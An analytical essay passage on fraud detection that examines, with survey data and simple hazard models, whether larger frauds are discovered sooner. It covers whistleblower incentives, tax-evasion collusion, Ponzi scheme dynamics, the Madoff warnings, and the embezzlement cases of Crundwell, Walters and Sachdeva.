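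Frauds were also shorter and less costly in organisations with a formal channel for tips, such as a hotline or web form. The median fraud there lasted 11 months and cost $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 in organisations without one. (ACFE's separate comparison of anti-fraud controls gives 12 and 17 months.) If the chance of discovery were the same every month, medians of 11 and 17 months would correspond to monthly chances of about 6% and 4%.

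As with surprise audits, employer size may explain part of the difference, since 85% of the organisations with at least 100 employees had a hotline, against 24% of smaller ones. But hotlines could plausibly help too, because they let employees bypass a boss who may be the thief. Whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel most often went to their direct supervisor.

On ACFE's figures, employees with fraud-awareness training were only slightly more likely than untrained employees to give a tip that exposed a fraud. Of the employees who gave such tips, 71% had been trained, and ACFE concludes that trained employees were more than twice as likely to give one. But 67% of the organisations in the survey trained their employees, so about two-thirds of the tipsters would have been trained even if training made no difference.

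The people who expose fraud at large public companies are more varied. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had started the exposure, which was not always the person the press later called the whistleblower. For example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing Enron, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous for it.

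Excluding cases that came to light through the company's own management left 152. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC 7%, so the people with a duty to find fraud exposed fewer cases than those who came across it in the course of other work.

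Dyck and colleagues found that easy access to inside information raised a potential informant's chance of being the one who exposed the fraud by about 15 percentage points, and a financial reward raised it by 23. The effect of access disappeared when they gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements. They suggest that when the stakes are high enough, outsiders will make the effort to investigate.

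The clearest evidence about rewards comes from health care. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The government pays a large share of American medical bills, so health-care employees are unusually likely to qualify for these rewards. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The three rewards that had been settled averaged $46.7 million.

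Other differences between industries could have produced this gap, so Dyck and colleagues checked several. Regulated industries in general did not have more employee whistleblowers. Companies with fewer layers of management did, perhaps because more staff could see what executives were doing, but the health-care effect remained after accounting for this. The prospect of a reward also did not seem to attract baseless accusations, since weak lawsuits were rarer in health care than elsewhere. The comparison still rests on few cases, because the whole sample had only 27 employee whistleblowers.

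Without a reward, people who spoke up usually ended up worse off. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost the client, compared with about 15% of those whose client's fraud came out some other way. These figures cover only people who chose to speak, so those who stayed silent may have expected worse.

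Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 had any effect. In the same year, a new auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The share of cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%, although the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also given them a reason to report fraud.

Rewards and publicity should also raise the scaling exponent β, because both incentives strengthen as the fraud grows. A whistleblower who receives a percentage of the recovered money gains more by exposing a larger fraud, and a journalist gets a better story. When Dyck and colleagues weighted cases by the size of the penalties, the media's share of exposures rose from 13% to 24%. A hotline should mainly raise *a*, because it is equally open to complaints about small and large thefts. Nobody seems to have measured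 either effect directly.

### When a firm can't choose who knows

Some tax evasion requires an employer to share the secret with its whole workforce. In *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015) ask why most people in rich countries pay most of the tax they owe, even though governments audit few taxpayers and impose modest penalties. Employers report wages to the tax authority, which makes it hard for an employee to understate them alone. But an employer and its staff could agree to report lower wages and share the savings.

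In Kleven and colleagues' model, such an agreement is fragile because many employees know about it and a large business needs accurate records to run its payroll and track its sales. Anyone who has seen those records can show them to the government. An employee might do so after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience, for a reward, or by accidentally handing an inspector the wrong file.

Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of doing this in a year. An agreement among five people then has a 5% chance of breaking down that year, one among a hundred has a 63% chance, and one among five hundred has a 99% chance. The calculation is the same as Grimes's, except that everyone counted here knows the secret and has access to proof. Low penalties and infrequent audits can then be enough to deter large firms, because an agreement that is almost certain to collapse isn't worth making.

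The evidence is consistent with discovery being likelier when more people are involved, but it doesn't isolate the effect of headcount. A US Internal Revenue Service study put the evasion rate at 56% for personal income that nobody else reports and below 5% for income subject to substantial reporting. Much of that gap could arise because a computer can compare an employer's report with the employee's tax return. Kleven and colleagues cite more direct evidence from research on Mexican payroll taxes, which found better enforcement among larger firms, but large firms may also attract more attention from inspectors.

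A company that underreports all its employees' wages needs all of them to keep quiet, including next month's recruits. Three embezzlers can choose one another for discretion, and each would risk prison by confessing. Kleven and colleagues' model is therefore compatible with ACFE's flat durations. Adding people steeply raises the risk of discovery when a scheme has to include everyone who works at the company, but may not raise it at all when the wrongdoers can choose their accomplices.

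### Seeing, telling and being heard

A contact makes discovery likelier only if they can see something wrong, have a reason to report it, and can reach someone who will act. These chances multiply. If a supplier has a 20% chance of noticing a false invoice in a given month, a 10% chance of reporting what it noticed, and a 50% chance that the company investigates, the supplier adds 1 percentage point to the monthly chance of discovery. Ten such suppliers acting independently would add nearly 10 points. If the company ignores every complaint, suppliers add nothing, however many there are.

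Most of the NSA's 30,000 employees could not see PRISM, so they should hardly count when estimating the odds of discovery. Klein could see part of the surveillance and was willing to talk, but the response was too weak to end it. Whitehurst had the expertise and the motive, but spent years writing to the wrong people. The health-care employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample probably saw no more than employees elsewhere, but they had far more to gain by telling.

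The odds of discovery therefore depend on how a fraud grows as well as how much it grows. A bookkeeper who puts larger sums through one complicit supplier adds no new observers, although the larger sums may draw the attention of existing ones. If the bookkeeper instead takes a little from each of five hundred customers' accounts, five hundred more people could notice the loss on their statements, and they would have a reason to report it and know whom to call.

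## Why do Ponzi schemes end, and do bigger ones end sooner?

The organiser of a Ponzi scheme has to keep expanding it, unlike a bookkeeper, who can steal the same amount every month for years. Later deposits pay the earlier investors, so the scheme needs more money each time payments fall due, and the organiser must keep approaching new people who might recognise the fraud. Ponzi schemes are therefore a natural place to look for a link between growth and discovery. But a scheme can also run out of money before anyone discovers the fraud, which makes the link harder to establish.

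### Why the money runs out

Suppose a promoter collects $10,000 from each of ten investors, promises them a 20% return after three months, and spends the money. The promoter then owes them $120,000, and needs $130,000 in new deposits to pay them and keep $10,000 to live on. The promoter promises the new investors 20% as well, so paying them and keeping another $10,000 takes $166,000 in the next round.

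| Quarter | Owed to earlier investors | New deposits needed | New investors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | $100,000 | 10 |
| 2 | $120,000 | $130,000 | 13 |
| 5 | $251,000 | $261,000 | 26 |
| 9 | $585,000 | $595,000 | 60 |
| 21 | $5.69 million | $5.70 million | 570 |

If the promoter can find at most fifty new investors a quarter, the scheme fails in the ninth quarter, after two years. With a promised return of 10%, it would last three years.

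How long a scheme lasts depends on its size relative to the number of people the promoter can still reach, so starting bigger shortens its life only if the supply of investors stays the same. With twenty initial investors and twice the living expenses, the 20% scheme fails after one year instead of two. If the promoter can also recruit a hundred people a quarter instead of fifty, it lasts two years again.

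Real investors often leave their returns in the scheme, which postpones the problem. If the first ten did so for five years, their accounts would show a total of $3.8 million, and the promoter would not have paid them anything. But the scheme would then be in serious trouble if many of them asked for their money at once.

### Collapse and detection

A Ponzi scheme can end by collapse, when it can no longer make its payments, or by detection, when somebody exposes it while it could still pay. The two are easy to confuse in practice, because investors who stop receiving payments complain, which can expose the scheme, and investors who read about a fraud ask for their money back, which can use up the money it has left.

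*A Model of Charles Ponzi* (Barlevy and Xavier, 2025) recounts how Ponzi, whose scheme gave these frauds their name, promised Bostonians a 50% return within 90 days, supposedly from trading international postal coupons. Police detectives sent to investigate were so impressed that they invested. In July 1920 the financial journalist Clarence Barron pointed out that the coupon trade could not support such payments, but deposits kept coming. In early August, Ponzi's press agent sold the *Boston Post* information that Ponzi was insolvent. The article set off a run, and Ponzi surrendered within weeks.

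Collapse is more like a deadline than a risk that recurs each month. If the 20% scheme above also had a constant 2% chance of detection each month, about 62% of such schemes would survive undetected for two years and then collapse. A researcher who knew only how long each scheme lasted would see a large cluster at two years and might conclude that older schemes are easier to detect, even though the chance of detection never changed.

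The chance of detection could also grow with the scheme. Suppose five people hear the sales pitch for every one who invests, and each listener has a 0.1% chance of making a report that ends the scheme. Fifty people hear the pitch in the first quarter, which gives about a 5% chance of detection. By the ninth quarter the promoter has to pitch to 300 people, and the chance is 26%. But a promoter who has paid investors on time for two years is more convincing than a new one, so the risk from each listener may fall.

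### When can a scheme get going?

US Federal Reserve economists Barlevy and Xavier ask why anyone would knowingly risk money on a scheme that may be unable to repay it. In their model, investors can earn a safe return on their own or give their money to a promoter who promises more. The promoter may be genuine or an impostor. Once deposits begin, investigators have the same chance of exposing an impostor in every period. If they fail, new investors decide how much to deposit, and the impostor then either pays the previous investors or runs off with the money.

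Let φ be the investors' initial estimate of the chance that the promoter is genuine, and μ the chance per period that investigators expose an impostor. Let z be what a dollar grows to in safe savings, divided by what the promoter says it will grow to. A Ponzi scheme is possible only if

φ < z and μ < (1 − z)/(1 − φ).

If safe savings earn 5% and the promoter offers 25%, z is 1.05/1.25, or 0.84. If investors think the promoter is equally likely to be genuine or an impostor, φ is 0.5, and the chance of exposure has to be below 32% per period for them to invest. Above that, even the first investors would expect to do better with safe savings, because the impostor would too often be exposed before the next deposits arrived.

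The requirement that φ be below z is more surprising, because it means investors must start out fairly sceptical. If they were 90% sure the promoter was honest, they would deposit all they had at once. Deposits could not grow after that, so an impostor would gain nothing by waiting and would steal the money at the first opportunity. This would be ordinary theft rather than a Ponzi scheme, since no earlier investors would be paid from later deposits.

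A Ponzi scheme lasts longer when trust builds slowly. If investors think a manager is 50% likely to be honest, and investigators with a 10% chance of exposing an impostor find nothing, investors should raise their estimate to about 53%. They should raise it further if they also thought an impostor might have run off by then. Deposits grow along with this trust. Once deposits stop growing, the impostor has no larger sum to wait for and stops paying investors, which ends the scheme even if deposits have not yet started to fall.

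Barlevy and Xavier also show that, when oversight is weak, schemes that promise lower returns can last longer. But a lower promised return gives investors less reason to accept the risk. If the promoter in the example offered 10% instead of 25%, the chance of exposure would have to be below about 9% for the scheme to start.

The model assumes that the chance of exposure is the same for a scheme of any size, which amounts to setting the scaling exponent β for detection to zero. It is therefore of little use for judging whether growth makes detection more likely.

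### The schemes that the SEC prosecuted

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) covers 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. The median scheme lasted 3.1 years, raised $14.7 million and had 150 investors. The averages were higher, at 4.3 years, $208 million and 3,127 investors, because a few schemes were very large.

A quarter of the schemes had ended by 1.8 years, half by 3.1 and three-quarters by 5.0. This implies that a surviving scheme's chance of ending was about 1.3% a month for the first 1.8 years, 2.6% until 3.1 years and 3.0% until five years. The average scheme lasted 4.3 years, so the longest-lived quarter must have continued for roughly another five years on average, which implies that the chance then fell to about 1.7% a month.

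The low hazard at the start is probably due partly to how the SEC works. Deason and colleagues date the end of each scheme from the SEC's first court filing, so the durations include the time its lawyers took to prepare a case. The SEC may also ignore many schemes that fail while young and small. The filing date doesn't distinguish schemes that ran out of money from schemes that somebody exposed, so these hazards combine collapse with detection.

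The timing of the cases suggests that collapse was often involved. The only quarters with ten or more cases were in 2008 and 2009, during the financial crisis, when investors wanted their money back and new deposits were scarce. The number of cases also tended to be higher in quarters when share prices fell. Deason and colleagues point out that enforcement budgets also tend to rise after a crash, so more policing could explain some of the increase.

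They then used a regression to see which features went with longer or shorter schemes. The outcome is the logarithm of duration, so a coefficient of −0.505 means multiplying the duration by exp(−0.505), or about 0.60.

| Feature of the scheme | Coefficient | Difference in duration |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised through mass media | −0.505 | 40% shorter |
| Perpetrator had a previous financial conviction | −0.318 | 27% shorter |
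| Paid recruiters or referral rewards | −0.119 | 11% shorter, not statistically significant |
| More than one perpetrator | −0.101 | 10% shorter, not statistically significant |
| Each kind of tie between perpetrator and victims | +0.184 | 20% longer |
| Targeted elderly people | +0.297 | 35% longer |

The ties were shared religion, shared ethnicity, family or friendship, and a previous business relationship. They probably make a scheme harder to detect and less likely to run out of cash, because friends and fellow worshippers may be slower to suspect the promoter and to withdraw their savings. A newspaper advertisement reaches strangers and regulators who have no such loyalty.

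The result for multiple perpetrators resembles the one for workplace fraud, where groups went undetected for as long as lone thieves. A 10% difference in a sample of this size could easily be due to chance.

Schemes that paid recruiters a commission raised about 61% more money than others but did not clearly end sooner. This is evidence against a strong effect of size on discovery, though the promoters who hired recruiters may have been better at fraud to begin with.

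Together, the features explain only about 13% of the variation in log duration and less than 2% of the variation in the amount raised. The data leave out much of what decides how long a scheme lasts, including how much cash the promoter kept in reserve. Most of the features come only from the SEC's court papers, so if the SEC's lawyers did not mention a scheme's church connection, the scheme is recorded as having none.

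The published version, *The role of accounting in Ponzi schemes* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2021), focuses on false accounts. According to the American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper*, regulators were about 40% less likely to detect schemes that used fake audit reports, and schemes that gave out false financial statements raised about 30% more from each investor. Since the SEC eventually caught every scheme in the original sample, the 40% presumably refers to the hazard, the chance that a scheme still running is caught in a given period. If the hazard is constant over time, a 40% reduction makes the average scheme last two-thirds longer.

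A fake audit would then lower *a*, as seniority does for workplace thieves, while false statements help the scheme grow. A promoter who used both could run a larger scheme for longer, which would make it look as if size protects a scheme from discovery.

### Online schemes that hardly hide

Moore, Han and Clayton, in *The Postmodern Ponzi Scheme*, followed 1,576 websites that promised absurdly high interest rates. They believe many investors knew these were Ponzi schemes and hoped to get out before the schemes collapsed. Specialist websites tracked which schemes were still paying. The researchers visited nine of these trackers almost daily from November 2010 to August 2011, and recorded when each scheme disappeared from them.

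Half of the schemes lasted no more than 28 days, but a quarter lasted over three months and a tenth over ten months. The daily hazard over a period is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the share of schemes running at the start to the share running at the end, divided by the number of days. For the first 28 days, this is ln(100/50)/28, or 2.5% a day.

| Age of the scheme | Still running at the start | Still running at the end | Hazard per day |
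|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 days | 100% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 28 days to 3 months | 50% | 25% | 1.1% |
| 3 to 10 months | 25% | 10% | 0.4% |

The hazard falls from 2.5% to about a sixth of that level. If it had not fallen, only about one scheme in 1,900 would have lasted ten months.

The hazard here is the risk of collapse, so its fall with age does not show that older schemes were better hidden. Differences in promised interest explain at least part of the fall. About half the schemes offered more than 10% a day, and nearly all of these were short-lived. Schemes that offered a few percent a day were more likely to survive, as were those that made investors commit their money for longer. The average hazard therefore falls as the schemes that promised the most drop out, much as it does when employers catch careless thieves first.

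Moore and colleagues allowed for the 187 schemes that were still running when the study ended. The schemes that were already running when it began are more of a problem. The trackers would have dropped others of the same age that had already collapsed, which probably makes long-lived schemes look somewhat more common than they were.

The investors were poor at warning one another. On four of the trackers, Moore and colleagues compared users' ratings with the trackers' own ratings a week before each scheme collapsed. Users gave the schemes an average score of 60%, while the trackers gave them 22%. People who had already invested needed newcomers' money to get paid, so they had a strong reason to recommend even a scheme they distrusted. A scheme that gains 100 investors therefore gains fewer than 100 potential informants.

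### Madoff and the sixteen-year response lag

Bernard Madoff's scheme grew into one of the largest frauds on record despite repeated warnings. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) is the SEC inspector general's summary of the SEC OIG report for a Senate committee. It reports six substantive complaints and two sceptical articles between 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008. The SEC responded with two investigations and three examinations of Madoff's investment business, but it never checked with an independent party that the trades had taken place.

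In 1992 the SEC suspected that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme. It made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but did not consider whether Madoff had taken it from other clients. Examiners asked for Depository Trust Company records, which could have shown whether any trades existed, but they got them from Madoff instead of directly from the clearing house. Kotz thought there was an "excellent chance" that a direct request would have exposed the fraud that year.

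The SEC received versions of one detailed complaint in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005. The last, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about thirty red flags. Other warnings came from a hedge fund manager in 2003, another firm's internal emails in 2004, an anonymous investor in 2005 and a "concerned citizen" in 2006.

In 2004 and 2005 two SEC offices were examining Madoff at the same time, and neither knew about the other until Madoff told one of them. One team drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers for trading data, but never sent it because the data would take too long to review. In the other examination, a financial institution replied that Madoff's account had shown no activity in the period when he claimed to be trading, but the official who received the reply did not follow it up.

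The response lag is sixteen years counting from 1992, just over eight counting from the first version of the detailed complaint, and about three counting from the last version. Even three years is roughly as long as a typical prosecuted scheme lasted.

Some of the warnings existed because the scheme was so large. According to the 2004 emails, Madoff could not be trading his options on an exchange, because the exchange did not have enough volume, and he could not plausibly have found private parties to take the other side. A small fund could have made the same claims without contradicting public trading figures. The evidence against Madoff therefore grew as the scheme did, but effective action became hardly more likely.

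Withdrawals ended Madoff's scheme. During the 2008 financial crisis, he could not meet investors' withdrawal requests. He confessed to his family, and his sons told the authorities. The SEC's records list an enforcement case, as they do for schemes that investigators uncovered, but Madoff's had already collapsed.

### Do the larger schemes last longer?

More recent counts are larger, but they are not enough to show whether bigger schemes end sooner. Ponzitracker, a database kept by the lawyer Jordan Maglich, lists 1,108 schemes from 2008 to 2023, with an average size of more than $70 million. Testing the effect of size would also require data on how long each scheme ran.

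Austin's *What Effect Has the SEC's Whistleblower Award Program had on Ponzi Schemes*, in the *Manitoba Law Journal*, looks at how long Ponzi schemes last. It covers SEC actions from August 2004 to August 2021, and its yearly counts add up to 578 schemes. After the SEC began paying whistleblowers in 2011, the median amount raised and the median number of victims both fell. The typical duration barely changed, with a slight upward trend over the whole period.

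Schemes that raised half as much per month did not last anywhere near twice as long, as they should have if the hazard rose in proportion to scale and nothing else changed. But these are medians for whole years, and other things did change. The rewards may have helped the SEC find small schemes sooner, which would cancel out any advantage of being small. Austin also suggests that publicity about Madoff may have made investors warier.

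Deason and colleagues' data allow a comparison between individual schemes. The correlation between the logarithm of the amount raised and the logarithm of duration was +0.33, so larger schemes tended to last longer. Combined with the quartiles for size and duration, this implies that a scheme that raised twice as much lasted about 12% longer. (The calculation assumes that both logarithms follow a bell curve.)

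That does not show that size protects a scheme, because the amount raised, like a workplace thief's total takings, keeps growing for as long as the scheme survives. The average amount raised per month, the total divided by the duration, is closer to what scale means here. The same correlation and quartiles imply that doubling this monthly amount instead shortens a scheme's life by about 6%. In the simple model, this corresponds to a β of roughly 0.1, or nearer zero if the few gigantic schemes get more weight. A β that small would mean that schemes that raise money faster end only slightly sooner and do far more damage.

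Errors in the start dates could by themselves produce a small β. If investigators date a scheme's start too early, the scheme looks longer and slower than it was, so slow schemes will seem to last longer even if pace has no effect.

The growth built into Ponzi schemes distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. The 20% scheme in the first example raises an average of about $151,000 a quarter in its first year and $259,000 a quarter over two years. If the SEC stopped one copy after a year and another after two, the second would appear to have raised money 70% faster, even though the schemes were identical. This makes fast schemes look long-lived, so the true β could be well above 0.1.

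A cleaner comparison would be to take schemes of the same age, rank them by how much they had raised so far, and see which ended in the following year. That requires each scheme's monthly deposits and a record of whether it ran out of money or somebody exposed it.

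## How did some embezzlers stay hidden for years while taking more?

Studying one thief whose yearly take grows avoids some of the problems of comparing different wrongdoers. Investigators have reconstructed how much a few well-known embezzlers stole each year.

Rita Crundwell was the comptroller, or chief finance official, of Dixon, Illinois, a city of about 16,000 people. Harriette Walters managed a unit that handled property tax refunds in Washington DC. Sujata "Sue" Sachdeva ran the finances of Koss Corporation, a headphone maker in Milwaukee.

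| | Crundwell | Walters | Sachdeva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total taken | $53.7 million | $48.1 million | About $34 million |
| Main period | 1990–2012 | 1989–2007 | 1997–2009 |
| Early yearly take | $181,000 (1991) | $32,000 (1989) | $2.2 million (year to June 2005) |
| Later yearly take | $5.8 million (2008) | $8.6 million (2004) | $8.5 million (year to June 2009) |
| Average growth between those years | 23% a year | 45% a year | 40% a year |
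| Others involved | No known accomplice | Relatives, friends and a bank manager | A senior accountant and other staff |
| Checks in place | Outside audits, council budget meetings | Approval of refunds, outside audits | Chief executive's approval of large invoices, yearly audit |
| What exposed it | A stand-in asked the bank for every city account | A teller at a new bank doubted a cheque | American Express telephoned the chief executive |

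### How the thefts grew

In December 1990 Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name and told nobody at City Hall. She moved city money into the account and spent it on more than 400 show horses, among other things. She also forged 159 State of Illinois invoices to satisfy the auditors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. Her take doubled about every three and a half years between 1991 and 2008. Chicago magazine (2012) put the theft at about $23 million up to 2006 and $30 million after that.

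Walters wrote refund cheques to real or invented companies that were owed nothing, and friends and relatives paid the cheques into their own accounts. *A Property Tax Scam* (Wells and McFadden, 2010) gives the amount she took each year, based on court documents. The amount grew unevenly. She took only $4,711 in 1992, and the total fell from $1.4 million in 1995 to $243,000 in 1996. She took almost 90% of the money in the last eight of the nineteen years.

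She wrote only one cheque in 1997, for $543,000, and it was her largest. She therefore needed at least sixteen cheques to take $8.6 million in 2004. The theft grew after 1997 because she wrote more cheques, which gave reviewers more chances to question one.

Sachdeva paid her personal bills with Koss's money, at first through cashier's cheques, which a bank issues and guarantees. The *Government's Sentencing Memorandum* (2010), from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Milwaukee, puts the theft at $2.7 million between September 1997 and June 2004, or about $33,000 a month. Over the next five and a half years, it averaged about $480,000 a month. She stole fastest at the end, taking $10.3 million between July and December 2009, more than in the whole previous financial year.

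### Control over one's own checks

Koss required its chief executive, Michael Koss, to approve every invoice of $5,000 or more. This rule should raise the scaling exponent β, because larger payments get more scrutiny. But it covered only invoices that went through the normal payment system, and the SEC's *Complaint* (2011) against the company alleges that Sachdeva ordered cashier's cheques and wire transfers outside it. Some of the cheques exceeded $100,000, and Michael Koss reviewed none of them.

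Sachdeva and her senior accountant, Julie Mulvaney, also took about $390,000 from petty cash, where payments under $5,000 needed no approval. That was only about 1% of what Sachdeva stole from mid-2004 onwards, so keeping each payment small played little part in her success.

Sachdeva's control over the records mattered much more. She could sign cheques, approve transfers, maintain the ledger and review the bank reconciliations, which compare a company's records with its bank's. She and Mulvaney could therefore alter both an entry and the reconciliation meant to catch it. This is a common blind spot, a weakness that makes a check miss every act of a certain kind. Adding a hundred false entries doesn't make such a check more likely to catch the theft, so its contribution to the hazard stays flat as the theft grows.

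Crundwell had similar control over Dixon's money. A former mayor told Chicago magazine that by the late 1980s Crundwell wrote the city's cheques, made its deposits and balanced its chequebook. She also collected its mail. In her *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office, she admitted that when she was away, she had a relative or colleague set her own letters aside, including the secret account's statements.

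Accounts differ on how strong the controls around Walters were. O'Reilly's *Case Study*, a book chapter on the fraud, calls them reasonably strong but notes that Walters oversaw them herself. The Washington Examiner's *Probe* reports that the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the city council, found them virtually nonexistent. The difference hardly matters when the thief is in charge of the controls.

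### Nothing independent to compare with

Victims can notice missing money only by comparing the accounts with what they expected to find. O'Reilly points out that Washington had no budget line for property tax refunds, so nobody could see that refunds were over budget. Walters's take more than doubled in 2000 and rose by 81% in 2004, but neither increase showed up as an overspend that a manager had to explain. At the peak, her cheques made up more than a third of all the city's tax refund money.

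Some of the later, larger thefts were easier to hide than the early ones. The assessed value of Washington's commercial property rose from $18.7 billion in 1999 to $40.4 billion in 2006, which presumably led more owners to dispute their tax bills and claim genuine refunds. Walters therefore had more payments to hide the thefts among, like the insider trader in Ma and colleagues' model.

Crundwell's theft averaged 28% of Dixon's budget in its last six years, according to Justia's summary of her appeal, *United States v. Crundwell* (2013). People noticed the shortage, but Crundwell told the council that the economy was weak and the state was late with its payments, and the city cut services. At Koss, false entries understated sales and overstated costs, so the theft looked like poor business results.

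The auditors relied heavily on what the thieves gave them, though they could have looked for evidence elsewhere. Some of Crundwell's invoices lacked the state's logo or misspelled "section", and one was dated 31 November. *Fraud in Dixon Illinois* (Sawayda, 2015) reports that the city's lawyer argued a phone call to the state's transport department would have exposed the fraud. The accounting firm, Clifton Gunderson, replied that auditors examine only a sample of documents and that its work did not require special tests for fraud. The city received about $35 million from the firm.

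If an auditor had seen all 159 invoices and had an independent 2% chance of recognising each as false, the chance of missing them all would have been only 4%. Checking only a sample could explain part of the failure, but an auditor who accepts one plausible-looking invoice without ringing the state will probably accept the next for the same reason.

Sachdeva knew that Koss's auditors examined bank records from June, the last month of the company's financial year, so she issued no fraudulent cashier's cheques that month. The records they examined therefore included none of those cheques, however much she took in the other eleven months. In Washington, outside auditors concluded that critical controls were "operating effectively", while the city's own audit agencies did not audit property tax refunds, the Washington Examiner reported.

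### Growth can pay for protection

As the thefts grew, people around the thieves had more to notice, but their willingness to treat what they saw as evidence of theft apparently did not grow as fast. Dixon's residents wondered how a city employee on about $80,000 a year could afford so many champion horses, and some concluded that the money came from prizes or an inheritance. The mayor later said he had raised his doubts with Clifton Gunderson, without result.

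Walters spent part of the stolen money on the people best placed to notice the theft. Wells and McFadden list payments to co-workers from one of her bank accounts. These payments rose from about $10,000 in 2001 to $432,000 in 2006, or 6% of what she stole that year. WilmerHale described a "culture of silence" in the office, though it could not establish that the recipients knew the refunds were false.

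She also won over staff at Bank of America, where her friends and relatives deposited many of the cheques. Walter Jones, a young branch manager, at first refused her gifts but later accepted up to $1,000 a visit. He was part of the scheme by 2000, the year her annual thefts rose from $1.2 million to $3.2 million. He eventually deposited almost $18 million in stolen refunds and received more than $366,000 in cash, according to *Former Bank Manager Sentenced to Over 6 Years in Prison* (2009), from the U.S. Attorney's Office in Maryland.

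In the simple model, Jones's help lowered *a*, and the larger theft gave Walters money to keep him helping. A record of only what she took would make it look as if stealing more did not raise her risk of discovery, because it would leave out the money she spent to lower that risk.

### Did growth give them away?

#### A clerk asks for everything

Crundwell took 12 weeks of unpaid leave in 2011, on top of four weeks' paid holiday. The city clerk, Kathe Swanson, did Crundwell's job while she was away. Crundwell usually told Swanson which bank accounts to ask about, but this time Swanson was in a hurry and asked about all of them, Sawayda writes. Swanson had never heard of one of the accounts, which showed payments for horses and jewellery.

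An unknown account in the city's name would have looked odd even with far less money in it, so the size of the theft had little to do with its discovery. Growth may still have helped indirectly, because Crundwell's success at horse shows took her away from the office more and more, which gave other people more chances to do her job. But earlier absences had not exposed her, and this one might not have either if Swanson had asked only for the usual accounts.

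The mayor took the statements to the FBI in the autumn of 2011, and agents arrested Crundwell the following April. She kept stealing while they built the case. She had averaged $5 million a year since 2006, and at that rate a five-month delay would have cost Dixon about $2 million.

#### A bank without a friendly manager

The size of the fraud had more to do with Walters's downfall. In late 2006 Bank of America's investigators noticed that Jones was depositing more cash than he earned in a year. He confessed to taking $145,000 from the account of Walters's niece, Jayrece Turnbull, and the bank fired him in February 2007. The group lost its most useful helper, although the refund fraud remained hidden.

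Turnbull then took a $410,000 refund cheque to another bank, SunTrust, where a teller asked for proof that the company named on the cheque existed. The documents she produced showed that she had set up the company after the cheque was dated. SunTrust held on to the money. Turnbull hired a lawyer to threaten the bank, which then called the FBI.

Walters's helpers had been depositing cheques that large for years, but now a bank employee with no stake in the fraud had to approve one. The niece also helped expose the fraud by continuing to fight over less than 2% of the roughly $24.5 million she had deposited since 2001.

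#### A card company sees both sides

From February 2008, Sachdeva had Koss's banks in Chicago wire money to American Express to pay her personal card bills. The transfers totaled more than $16 million by December 2009, most of what she took in that period. The banks sent 17 transfers in October 2009 alone, totaling $1.5 million. On 18 December, a caller from American Express told Michael Koss that company money was paying for her card, according to the Wisconsin Court of Appeals' *Koss Corporation v. Park Bank* (2017).

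The size of those bills may well have prompted the call. Sachdeva's faster method of stealing, by wire transfer, also let an outsider see clearly that a company's money was going to an employee's personal account. Of the three cases, hers gives the strongest reason to think that growth led to discovery.

Koss's own bank, Park Bank, issued 359 cashier's cheques at her request or Mulvaney's between December 2004 and December 2009. The employee responsible for Koss's accounts called the number "strange", but only after the fraud came out. Koss sued the bank and lost. Under Wisconsin law, a bank in this position is not liable for negligence alone, which gives it less reason to question such requests.

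Sachdeva was also running out of money to steal. By the end she had drawn more than $5.8 million on the company's previously unused credit line, and in the last half-year she stole at about half the rate of the company's sales the year before. Even without the telephone call, Koss would soon have struggled to pay its bills. Growing thefts can therefore end in something like the collapse of a Ponzi scheme, although neither Dixon nor Washington reached that point.

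In all three cases, the decisive evidence came from a record or a person outside the thief's control. The SEC could have obtained the same kind of evidence about Madoff by asking the clearing house directly. A thief who has to use new banks or payment methods to take more is more likely to run into such a record or person, but one who can repeat the old method may take much more without exposing the theft to any new independent observer.

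### Do slow thefts last longer?

A broader study of financial companies gives some support to the idea that patient thieves do better. In *Insider Threat Study*, a report for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues (2012) examined 80 frauds, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders. On average, the frauds went undetected for almost 32 months. The researchers concluded that criminals who worked "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer.

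Frauds shorter than 32 months caused an average loss of about $380,000, while longer ones caused about $480,000. Since the longer frauds cost only about a quarter more, the embezzlers behind them almost certainly stole less per month. We would expect this if stealing faster raised the chance of being caught in any given month.

But splitting frauds by how long they lasted is a weak test of whether stealing faster leads to discovery. Someone who steals a large sum quickly and then leaves will fall into the short group whether or not the pace caused the discovery, and a few such thefts can greatly raise that group's average. The study also included only discovered frauds. In ACFE's newer and much larger survey, by contrast, typical monthly losses were roughly steady across frauds lasting up to four years. The results could differ because the studies covered different kinds of employer, or because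 ACFE used medians, which a few huge thefts hardly affect.

Crundwell, Walters and Sachdeva fit "low and slow" only at the beginning. Each started with sums that were small by their later standards, but by the end each was taking more in a month than most workplace thieves take in total. Starting slowly may have given them time to learn which checks worked and to gain control of them. It may equally have given them time to be promoted, as Walters was in 2001. In ACFE's data, too, frauds by more senior employees tend to last longer.

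### Why record-breaking thieves are a poor sample

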